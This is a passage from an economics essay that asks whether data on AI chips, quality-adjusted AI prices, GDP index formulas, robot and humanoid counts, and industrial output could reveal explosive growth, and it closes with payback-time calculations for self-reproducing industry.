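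AI chip capacity has grown much faster than 58% a year, but from almost nothing. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the 20.2 million H100-equivalents of March 2026 could do about 4 × 10²². That is about 6,000 times Hilbert and López's total for 2007, or growth of about 61% a year. The comparison is crude, since an 8-bit operation accomplishes less than a typical computer instruction and the 2026 figure leaves out all ordinary computers and phones. Still, it suggests the AI boom may not have pushed world computing capacity far above its old trend.

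A growth rate above 30% in computing capacity is almost useless as a sign of explosive economic growth, because capacity grew faster than that throughout the period Hilbert and López studied and no economic explosion occurred. A sharp fall in that rate would be more informative. If additions of AI chips stopped growing for several years, an AI-driven growth explosion would become much less likely, unless better software made up for the shortfall in hardware.

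Computing could grow so fast with so little effect on GDP because chain-weighting gives little weight to products on which people spend little. If AI computing grew 150% a year (to 2.5 times its previous level) and made up 1% of spending, it would add 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth. To lift an economy's growth from 3% to 30%, it would have to make up about 18% of spending. Both figures rest on the generous assumption that every extra operation is extra real output.

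AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US real GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate cited by Epoch AI. That was almost 40% of all growth, and more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. This is large for one sector, but explosive growth would require 27 percentage points.

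### Can AI chips replace workers?

An obvious objection is that the historical record doesn't apply, because AI can do the work of people and earlier computers could not. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how much work that might be. From projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, they calculated how many chips manufacturers could make. They concluded that the computing capacity produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using models that need less computing power. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do.

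If such agents really were substitutes for workers, steady growth in computing would eventually cause a sudden acceleration in the supply of labor. Suppose an economy has 100 human workers and enough chips to do the work of one more, and that chip capacity grows 2.6 times a year:

| Year | Human workers | AI worker-equivalents | Growth of total labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – |
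| 1 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 6.8 | 4% |
| 3 | 100 | 17.6 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 45.7 | 24% |
| 5 | 100 | 118.8 | 50% |

Computing grows at the same rate in every row, so its growth rate would give no warning of an explosion. The decades in which computing boomed and GDP did not are therefore consistent with a future explosion, but they aren't evidence for one.

The weak point is the assumption that an hour of an agent's time replaces an hour of a person's. Electronic computers also replaced labor, including that of people whose job title was "computer." By Nordhaus's measure, a modern machine does the work of trillions of people calculating by hand. This didn't add the equivalent of trillions of workers to the economy, because extra arithmetic soon became worth very little. People moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and those tasks limited growth.

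AI could be different because of its breadth. A machine that can do only arithmetic runs out of valuable arithmetic, while one that can do most jobs could move on to whatever is still scarce. But I see no way to infer breadth from a chip count, because the same chips could be running a system that does 5% of the tasks in the economy or 95%.

 Evidence about breadth has to come from how people use the chips.

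Demand for AI is growing. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has been rising about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as its estimate of growth in supply, so most of the new chips are probably not idle. But a token in an automatic search summary counts the same as one in a program that replaces a week of an engineer's work, so token counts, like chip counts, don't measure the value of the work done.

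Much of the capacity isn't yet doing work for customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but less than a third of it went to serving users of its Claude models, and most of the rest paid for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For a company in that position, installed capacity is a better indicator of the AI systems it hopes to sell in a year or two than of how much human work its current ones are replacing.

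## Adjusting for the quality of computers and AI models

H100-equivalents account for faster chips but not for better AI models. They also don't measure the work that chips do in money, so statisticians can't add it to the output of the rest of the economy. Statisticians faced the same problems with computers decades ago. Economists who apply methods similar to those used for computers have estimated that AI output grows by more than 2,000% a year.

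The number of computers bought and the amount spent on them can both be misleading. Suppose a company buys 100 computers at $1,000 each, and a year later buys 100 more that are twice as fast for the same price. The number and the spending are the same in both years, but the company gets twice as much computing in the second. To measure that increase, statisticians need a price index that holds the quality of computers constant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* notes that hard drive capacity rose 3,700% over one period, and that an index showing no change in computer prices would have been biased upward.

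### Two ways to hold quality constant

The matched-model method compares the price of the same model in two periods and averages the changes over many models. When a better model replaces an old one, statisticians can ask the manufacturer what the improvement cost. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)*, a price rises from $1.25 to $2.00, or 60%, and the producer values the improvement at 50 cents. The adjusted price is $1.50, so the quality-adjusted increase is 20%. This cost adjustment works badly for computers, because new ones are often both better and cheaper to make.

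A hedonic price index instead estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. In its simplest form, economists take prices from two years and fit the equation

ln *P* = *a* + *b* ln *X* + *dD* + *ε*

where *P* is a product's price, *X* is its performance, *D* is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, and *ε* is whatever the equation can't explain. The coefficient *b* shows how much more buyers pay for better performance. The coefficient *d* is the change in log price at constant performance, so the price index changes by a factor of exp(*d*). Products with several important characteristics need a separate term for each.

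An invented example shows how far the two methods can differ:

| Chip | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| B | 2 | $200 | $200 |
| C | 2 | – | $120 |
| D | 4 | – | $240 |

Only chips A and B are on sale in both years, and their prices don't change, so a matched-model index shows no change. A hedonic regression on the new chips of each year (A and B, then C and D) gives *b* = 1 and *d* = ln 0.6 = −0.51, which means quality-adjusted prices have fallen 40%. If customers buy one of each new chip, spending rises from $300 to $360. Dividing this 1.2-fold rise by the price index gives 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, so the real quantity has doubled, matching the increase in the chips' total speed.

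The measured fall also depends on which prices the regression includes. Adding the year 2 prices of A and B shrinks it to 14%, though few people would still pay $200 for chip B when chip C is equally fast and costs $120.

### Computers in the US accounts

Until December 1985, the US national accounts held the price index for computers at 100, as if computers never became cheaper. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then introduced hedonic indices that it had developed with IBM. The first covered 1969–85, and the Bureau later extended the series back to 1959, according to *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000). The Bureau's *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)* (2026) falls from 41,957 in 1978 to 100 in 2017. By that measure, a dollar bought about 420 times as much computer in 2017 as in 1978, and prices fell by an average of 14%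 a year.

From 1995 to 1999, the average price paid for a personal computer fell about 7.7% a year, while the official hedonic index fell 33.3% a year. Some observers suspected that the hedonic method had inflated American growth, but Landefeld and Grimm calculated that the gap between the two measures added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to GDP growth. They also cited a matched-model index in which desktop prices fell 30.6% a year, compared with 31.0% in a hedonic index built from the same data. The two methods gave similar results because manufacturers cut the prices of old models whenever better ones appeared.

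Hedonic indices can also overstate improvements in quality. Feenstra and Knittel argue in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that people buy more computing power than they currently need because they expect future software to require it. If so, a computer with twice the power doesn't deliver twice the benefit when it is new.

### When Intel stopped cutting its prices

Matched-model indexes worked less well in the 2000s. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) examines the prices that Intel, the dominant maker of computer processors, posted for its desktop chips. Intel cut the price of every chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 20% of the chips introduced in 2010–2012. The official index followed these nearly constant prices and missed the improvement in new chips, as the matched-model index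 does in the example above.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test performance, chips in their first year | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test performance, all listed chips | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical specifications, chips in their first year | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All figures are yearly averages. Byrne and colleagues prefer the second index, which measures quality by how fast chips complete standard computing tasks. The index based on technical specifications became inaccurate because clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, stopped rising after 2004. Chips were overheating, so Intel improved them in other ways, such as by putting several processors on one chip. H100-equivalents have a similar weakness because they rely on a single technical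 specification.

Correcting an error of 36 percentage points a year in the price of processors would hardly have changed real GDP growth, because most processors are intermediate goods that other companies build into computers. These processors enter GDP directly only through exports minus imports, and American trade in chips was roughly in balance.

### Estimating the output of AI

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to apply quality adjustment to AI. Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of the electricity used by American AI data centres, then use the mix of chips and the power each chip needs to work out how many hours the chips ran. They multiply these hours by rental prices to get spending on AI computing, and by the chips' speed to get physical computing output. They then assume that half of this computing goes to inference and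 half to training and research.

Korinek and McKelvey adjust training and inference for quality separately. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) had sorted these models into tiers by benchmark score in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, and Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price per token in each tier from month to month. That price falls about 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier. But models' answers to the same questions also become 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so the price of inference falls 94% a year.

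| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on AI computing | $90 billion | $219 billion | 142% |
| Physical computing, in H100-equivalents | 3.4 million | 10.7 million | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | – | – | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training | – | – | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | – | – | 2,271% |
| "AI GDP" at current prices | $102 billion | $251 billion | 145% |
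| Real "AI GDP" | – | – | 2,658% |

"AI GDP" treats the AI sector as a separate economy that sells AI services to the rest of the country, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labor. Korinek and McKelvey assume that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of the computing used to provide them. Their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) urges statistical agencies to start publishing separate accounts for the AI economy.

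Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the figures depend on several strong assumptions. They had little evidence for the equal split between inference and training. If inference made up only a third of computing nationwide, which is still more than its share of Anthropic's computing costs, growth in quality-adjusted output would drop from 2,271% to about 1,780%.

The method also assumes that AI companies' profit margins stay fairly constant, because it combines an estimate of costs with an index of selling prices. If companies cut their prices by accepting lower margins, the method would wrongly count the price cuts as technical progress. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raised a similar concern about Intel, whose dominance allowed it to change its margins.

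An alternative calculation from worldwide chip sales has spending growing 166% in 2025, reasonably close to the American figure. For 2024 it gives 291% instead of 145%. The two methods cover different areas and both use some data from Epoch AI, so the comparison is only a modest check on the spending figures. It doesn't test the quality adjustment, which accounts for most of the growth above 2,000%.

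### How fast AI prices are falling

Other researchers find that prices fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores from January 2025 to July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that between 2020 and 2026 token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class.

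| Estimate | Yearly fall in price |
| --- | --- |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | 94% |
| Du, economy models | 47% |
| Du, mid-tier models | 36% |
| Zhu, hedonic index | 40% |
| Zhu, matched models | 7% |

Zhu's two results resemble those for Intel's chips. AI companies seldom change the price of an existing model, so nearly all the improvement comes from new models, which a matched-model index largely misses. The hedonic estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, and it is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Some models' training data may have included the test questions. Leaving out six suspect reference points lowers the estimated price fall by 0.40 to 0.51 in logs under two of Zhu's methods, which is most or all of the main estimate of 0.51.

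The different periods explain some of the gap between 40% and 94%, but using the lowest price in each tier probably contributes too. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and that these differences persist. When a cheap open model enters a tier, the lowest price can immediately drop by 90%, even if most customers keep paying for the model they already use. The 94% figure therefore applies best to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model with an adequate score.

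Price per token may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task. Customers want completed tasks, and Zhu's data don't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen.

### One set of data, three growth rates

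Even with perfect prices, the contribution of AI to economic growth would depend on the index formula. Let *p*₀ and *q*₀ be the price and quantity of a good in the first year and *p*₁ and *q*₁ those in the second, with sums taken over all goods. The three standard quantity indices are

Laspeyres = Σ*p*₀*q*₁ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀

Paasche = Σ*p*₁*q*₁ / Σ*p*₁*q*₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index uses the old prices and the Paasche index uses the new ones, as in the example of apples and brass. The Fisher index, which the US accounts use, is the geometric mean of the two. When prices change by a few per cent, all three indexes give nearly the same result.

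At the pace of AI, they don't. Final sales of domestic product, which are close to GDP, were $29,244 billion in 2024 and $30,747 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product* (2026). Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP therefore rose from 0.35% to 0.82% of the economy, while its real output grew 27.6-fold. If AI were a final product and nothing else in the economy grew, total growth would be:

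| Formula | Calculation | Growth of the whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | 0.0035 × (27.6 − 1) | 9.3% |
| Paasche | 1 / (0.9918 + 0.0082 / 27.6) − 1 | 0.8% |
| Fisher | √(1.093 × 1.008) − 1 | 5.0% |

The Laspeyres result is high because it values the large AI output of 2025 at the prices of 2024, when AI was expensive. The Paasche result is low because, at 2025 prices, the AI output of 2024 would have been worth about $9 billion instead of $102 billion, so growth started from a small base.

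The Fisher result also depends on how often statisticians update the weights. If the same growth took place evenly over four quarters and they linked the index every quarter, AI would add about 2 points instead of 5. Quarterly linking seems more sensible, since annual weights become badly out of date when prices fall 94% a year. But the official annual growth rate uses annual weights.

How often the index is linked could eventually affect whether measured growth passes the 30% threshold. If AI's share of GDP and its real output both kept growing at their 2025 rates, AI would add 11 percentage points to growth in 2026 and 25 in 2027 under the annual Fisher index, compared with about 5 and 11 under quarterly linking. An observer who saw only the annual figure for 2027 might conclude that explosive growth had nearly begun, even though much of the acceleration came from linking the index annually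 rather than quarterly.

Korinek and McKelvey put the upper bound on the boost to US growth at 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The annual Fisher calculation gives 2.1 and 5.0. About half a point of the 5.0 would appear without any quality adjustment because spending on AI grew, and excluding it brings the two 2025 figures closer together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported growth of 2.1% in 2025. Adding the whole upper bound would nearly triple that to about 6%, which is still far from explosive growth.

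The choice of deflator matters at least as much as that of formula. If all AI prices fell 40% a year, as in Zhu's hedonic index, real AI GDP would have grown about fourfold in 2025. AI would then have added 0.8 points under the annual Fisher index instead of 5.

Korinek and McKelvey's growth figure of 2,271% also depends on the index formula. It is the simple average of 3,754% for inference and 788% for training, which amounts to a Laspeyres index. A Fisher index of the same two components would give about 1,750%.

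### Benchmark scores and economic value

Korinek and McKelvey assume that every improvement in AI passes fully into final output, so their figure of 4 points is an upper bound. In practice, companies buy much of AI's output as an intermediate good. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts but sells no more contracts than before, and no better ones, a sixteenfold improvement in the AI adds nothing to the firm's real output. The firm may need fewer people for the same work, but GDP rises only if the people it no longer needs produce something else.

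Another objection is that benchmarks don't measure what AI is worth to its users. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) suggests that extra speed and power may be much less valuable beyond a certain point, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value. Ordinary price theory supports this, because if the price of inference falls 94%, the last use people find for it is worth only about 6% as much as before.

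Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks, which resembles Feenstra and Knittel's point about computers. On the other hand, their estimate starts from computing rather than sales, so it includes AI services that people use for free. Revenue does not capture the benefits of these services.

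The wider economy doesn't yet show a large effect from AI. Soto and colleagues compared American industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the highly exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. They note that new technologies often take years to raise productivity, so this is only weak evidence about what AI will do later.

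### Has GDP missed a technological boom before?

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. Output per hour in the United States grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Some attributed the slowdown to faulty statistics, because smartphones, search engines and social networks seemed to be improving life in ways that GDP didn't record.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated that the slowdown had reduced annual U.S. output by $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person, by 2015. He tested whether mismeasurement could explain the slowdown. Dozens of countries had slowed down, and those that made or used more digital technology had not slowed more than the others. The largest published estimate of the benefits people get from the internet without paying was less than a third of the missing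 output. For mismeasurement to explain the whole gap, productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise 363% in 11 years.

Syverson also considered whether companies were paying workers to make products that they gave away. That would raise measured national income above measured output, and income had been higher since 2004. But the gap first appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from high profits rather than wages. He considered none of these tests decisive, but together they make it hard to attribute the slowdown to measurement error.

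The errors in official statistics could explain the slowdown in US productivity growth only if they had grown over time. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found that they hadn't. Errors in computer prices mattered more in 1995–2004, when the United States still made more of its own hardware. Correcting them raised growth both in that period and after 2004, but it raised the earlier growth more, which made the slowdown slightly larger.

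Korinek and McKelvey agree with this conclusion about the past and don't claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect GDP today, but they argue that this could change. Better chips and free websites helped people work or enjoy their time, so the gains were limited by what people could do with them. AI may instead replace human labor, which would remove that limit. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages rather than with the price of last year's models. The price of AI services might stop falling so fast, and growth in AI capacity could suddenly start to show up in GDP.

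This is a good reason not to treat the internet as a reliable guide to AI, but it doesn't show that an AI boom would be missing from GDP. If AI replaced workers throughout the economy, companies could make more cars and build more houses, and statisticians would count them as usual. Errors in measuring the price of AI would mainly affect how much of the growth was attributed to each industry.

GDP is more likely to miss gains in services when statisticians measure their output by cost. In 2000, Landefeld and Grimm wrote that about 20% of American GDP still relied on methods based on costs or inputs, which tend to assume that productivity doesn't grow. If a government office replaced half its staff with cheap AI and handled the same number of cases, these methods could show a fall in output.

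## Counting robots and industrial output

A growth explosion would eventually have to reach physical production, because people or machines have to build the houses, power plants and chip factories. Robots are the obvious thing to count, but steel, cement and machine tools have much longer records, which include the very fast growth of the United States during the Second World War and of China after 2000.

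### What the robot figures count

Most robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association. IFR's *Contents WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) indicates that its definition of an industrial robot is based on an international standard, ISO 8373, with some refinements. The standard defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled arm or similar manipulator that moves in three or more axes and that people can reprogram for different jobs. This includes a welding arm in a car factory but excludes a bottling line, however few workers it needs, because the line can only fill bottles.

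IFR publishes yearly installations, which are a flow, and the "operational stock" of robots in service. It estimates the stock rather than counting it directly, and has long assumed that a robot works for twelve years and then leaves service. The stock is therefore roughly the sum of the last twelve years' installations.

The latest figures fit that rule. The stock was 4,664,000 robots in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). It grew by 9%, or about 420,000, in 2025. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, so about 180,000 must have dropped out of the count. That is roughly the number installed in 2013, though how many of those robots actually stopped working is unknown.

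The assumed service life would matter less during explosive growth. If installations grow 10% a year, a service life of 15 years instead of 12 makes the stock 12% larger. At 30% growth, it makes the stock only 2% larger, because nearly all robots are new. At today's pace, though, the assumption can make growth in the stock appear to slow when it hasn't. Factories installed about 220,000 robots in 2014 and 400,000 in 2017, and all of these will leave the count by 2029. Even if installations rise as IFR forecasts, measured growth of the stock would fall to about 6% a year by then, whether or not factories scrap their old robots.

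### The newest figures

The world now has 5 million industrial robots in service, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

| Country | Installations in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
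| World | over 600,000 | +11% |

At 9% a year, the stock of robots doubles in eight years. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, puts the last doubling at six years and tentatively suggests that a doubling might take about a year if AI supplied all the labor. So far, growth has slowed slightly. IFR expects installations to grow 9% in 2026, then about 7% a year to reach 806,000 in 2029.

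China accounts for all of the recent growth in robot installations. Subtracting China's installations from the world total shows that other countries installed about 247,000 robots in both 2024 and 2025. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that installations in the European Union fell 11%. The Union's stock of industrial robots still passed 700,000, a record, according to IFR's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026).

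Robot installations grew by more than 30% in some Chinese industries. Carmakers installed 38% more robots than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms installed 44% more, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The increase among metal and machinery firms is notable because they make the equipment that other factories use. But one year is weak evidence of sustained growth, since installations in China also jumped by about half in 2021, then rose only about 10% in total over the next three years.

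IFR also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees. The world average is 152, compared with 469 in Germany and 873 in Singapore, according to IFR's *Press releases* (2026). Density is useful for seeing how far automation has gone, but it also rises when a factory lays off workers without buying any robots.

### Humanoid robots

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing far faster than 30% a year. How many there are depends on who is counting.

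| Count | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFR | 7,000 | – |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Chinese application alliance, Chinese makers only | – | over 30,000 |
| Chinese industry committee, China only | – | over 40,000 |

IFR's figure is low partly because it excludes consumer and military machines, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), and partly because it counts only robots taller than 140 cm, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The other 2025 figures come from three market research firms and appear in Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations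 Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

The most reliable counts for 2026 appear to be those from Counterpoint Research, in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and IDC, summarised in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Both firms break their totals down by maker and by use, and the totals are close. But they disagree about the Chinese maker Unitree, which Counterpoint credits with over 7,000 robots and IDC with about 5,000. The two highest counts come from Chinese industry groups. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the other. Counterpoint may have missed nearly half the market, but a much looser definition by the industry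 group seems likelier to explain most of the gap between its count and the figure of more than 40,000.

Global humanoid robot shipments exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint's latest figures, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

IDC's growth rate of 432% compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when makers must have shipped about 4,700 robots. That leaves over 13,000 for the second half of 2025. Shipments then grew by a little under 90% in the first half of 2026. Much of the increase had therefore happened by the end of 2025, though shipments were still doubling in about seven months.

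Forecasts and company targets can run well ahead of deliveries. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth quarter to reach that figure, more than three times as many as in the third. The Chinese company UBTECH raised its 2026 target for one model to 5,000, after delivering about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half.

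Most of the robots that reach customers aren't doing ordinary paid work. IDC found that over 85% of those shipped in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's breakdown for early 2026, entertainment, research and training-data production still accounted for more than 60%, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%. The IFR's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were piloting single-digit, or sometimes double-digit, numbers of robots per plant.

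Counterpoint's shares imply that factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in half a year. At the 2025 rate, factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time. IDC puts humanoid sales for the half-year at $740 million, which is far too small to affect GDP. But if shipments tripled every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would pass IFR's forecast for industrial robots in 2029, so humanoid shipments are still worth tracking.

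### Indices of industrial production

An index of industrial production combines the output of factories, mines and utilities, but leaves out services, farming and construction. Statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of industrial value added, much as in chain-weighted GDP. The US Federal Reserve publishes its index about two weeks after each month ends, well before GDP figures are available.

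The Federal Reserve's industrial production index is based only partly on physical counts, such as tonnes or vehicles. Where the Federal Reserve lacks timely figures for an industry, it may estimate output from hours worked, allowing for the usual trend in output per hour. Suppose robots replace half the workers in such an industry and production stays the same. Hours fall by half, and the first estimate of output could fall nearly as much. Later surveys of factory sales would correct the error, but until then the index would show the industry's output falling during the automation an observer was watching for.

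Steel and cement tonnage are physical measures of industrial output. Steel goes into buildings, vehicles and machinery, so its tonnage reflects activity across much of industry. Cement is heavy and cheap, so it is rarely shipped far, and its output is a good guide to local construction. Neither measure shows how people use what gets built. Tonnage can also rise because officials reward producers for it, as happened in the Soviet Union.

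Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, are a more relevant indicator because factories use them to make other machines, including more machine tools. Orders for them change before production does, but they are volatile. Orders to Japanese makers fell by more than two-thirds in 2009, then more than doubled in 2010 but remained below their 2007 level. Counting growth only above the previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do for world output, would have prevented the 2010 rebound from being mistaken for explosive growth.

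### The fastest records

American war production is probably the best-known example of explosive growth in physical output. The table uses official production counts, the Federal Reserve's index as published at the time, and real GDP figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships, million deadweight tons | Growth of industrial production | Growth of real GDP |
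| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 15% | 9% |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 1.2 | 30% | 18% |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 8.1 | 23% | 19% |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 19.2 | 20% | 17% |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 16.3 | −2% | 8% |

Aircraft production rose 16-fold in four years, doubling every year on average, and the aircraft were also getting heavier. Shipbuilding grew about sevenfold in 1942 alone. Yet total industrial production reached 30% growth only once, and GDP never did. Part of the boom was a change in what factories made, since carmakers had stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and switched their plants to weapons. The economy also started with millions of unemployed people, and putting them to work could raise output only once. Machine tool shipments were a leading indicator. They rose from about $200 million in 1939 to a peak of $1.3 billion in 1942, two years before aircraft production peaked.

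China's expansion was slower but lasted longer and covered far more of the economy.

| China | 2000 | 2010 | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles, million | 2.1 | 18.3 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Crude steel, million tonnes | 129 | 639 | 17% | 4.3 years |
| Cement, million tonnes | 597 | 1,882 | 12% | 6.0 years |
| Electricity, TWh | 1,356 | 4,207 | 12% | 6.1 years |
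| Real GDP, official | – | – | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

Every physical series in the table grew faster than GDP, as one would expect while a country is building its cities and factories. But between 2014 and 2024, cement output fell by more than a quarter while official GDP grew by about three-quarters. Judging the Chinese economy by cement would therefore have overstated its growth in the first decade and indicated a slump in the second.

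### What the counts leave out

A robot count gives equal weight to a small arm that places phone components and a large one that lifts car bodies. It also misses improvements in the robots themselves. If the average robot in service did 10% more work each year, the work done by a stock growing 9% would grow about 20% (1.09 × 1.10 − 1). A count that combines different kinds of robot is even less informative. Sales of consumer robots, mostly household machines, rose 37% to 34.2 million in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz. That growth passes the 30% threshold but is weak evidence about the economy. The figures also come from a sample of suppliers that changes from year to year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing its reports.

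Automation can also proceed without robots. Refineries, for example, run with few workers and few robot arms. Davidson and Hadshar expect that in the first stage of an industrial explosion, people will do manual work under AI direction, for example through earpieces or phones. They guess that better workers (2×), better-run firms (3×) and more people in manual jobs (2×) could together raise physical output about tenfold. They describe their note as rough, and top firms may owe their lead to things that AI can't copy. But if anything like this happened, it would show up in steel and electricity data long before it showed up in the robot stock.

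People also disagree about whether current robot figures are a useful guide to future ones. Sceptics of explosive growth point out that machines have been taking over tasks for decades and the number of robots has grown by around 10% a year, yet economic growth has not sped up. Others reply that current robots do narrow jobs, which limits how many factories want, and that demand would be very different for a robot that could do most manual work. I think they are right about demand, but this doesn't show that anyone could build the new robots quickly, so production figures are worth watching.

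Finally, industry is a minority of the economy. Manufacturing makes up about 15% of world GDP. If manufacturing output doubled in a single year while everything else grew 3%, GDP would grow about 18%, about as fast as it did in wartime America. As goods became cheaper, spending would probably shift further towards services, whose output isn't measured in tonnes.

### What would count as evidence

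The most convincing pattern would be world output of machine tools, the stock of robots and electricity generation all doubling within two years, and then doubling again. A two-year doubling means growth of 41% a year. Chinese steel and electricity output never sustained that rate, even from a low base. American aircraft production did during the Second World War, but US electricity generation grew only about 12% a year, so that boom would have correctly failed the combined test. Each series can also mislead for a different reason. Machine tool orders bounce back after slumps, estimates of the robot stock depend on an assumed service life, and electricity generation rises when drivers switch to electric cars.

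The test is strict, and it could miss a real explosion in its early years. Energy use might grow only 11–27% a year while output grew 30%, and electricity use could also lag. If machine tools and robots grew 40% a year for several years while electricity use grew more than 10%, that would already be unprecedented for the world as a whole. In 2025 the robot stock grew 9% and world electricity use grew about 3%.

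## Calculating how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

To estimate how fast machines could multiply if they did all the work, researchers use payback time, which is how long equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to make it. The growth rate of the industrial robot stock, 9% a year, is a poor guide because people still do most of the work. Payback time gives a benchmark for the physical indicators by showing how fast machines, metals and electricity could grow after full automation, and which would speed up first.

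### A single industry

Take the earlier model in which machines make everything, including more machines, but let some of them wear out. If $100 of machines produces $60 of new ones a year and $10 wears out, the stock grows at

*g* = *a* − δ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year

where *a* is yearly output per unit of capital and δ is the share that wears out. The payback time is 1/*g*, or two years. The stock doubles sooner, in ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.4 years, because new machines start making others at once. A continuous rate of 0.5 therefore means growth of 65% over a year, and the 30% threshold for explosive growth corresponds to a rate of ln 1.3 = 0.26.

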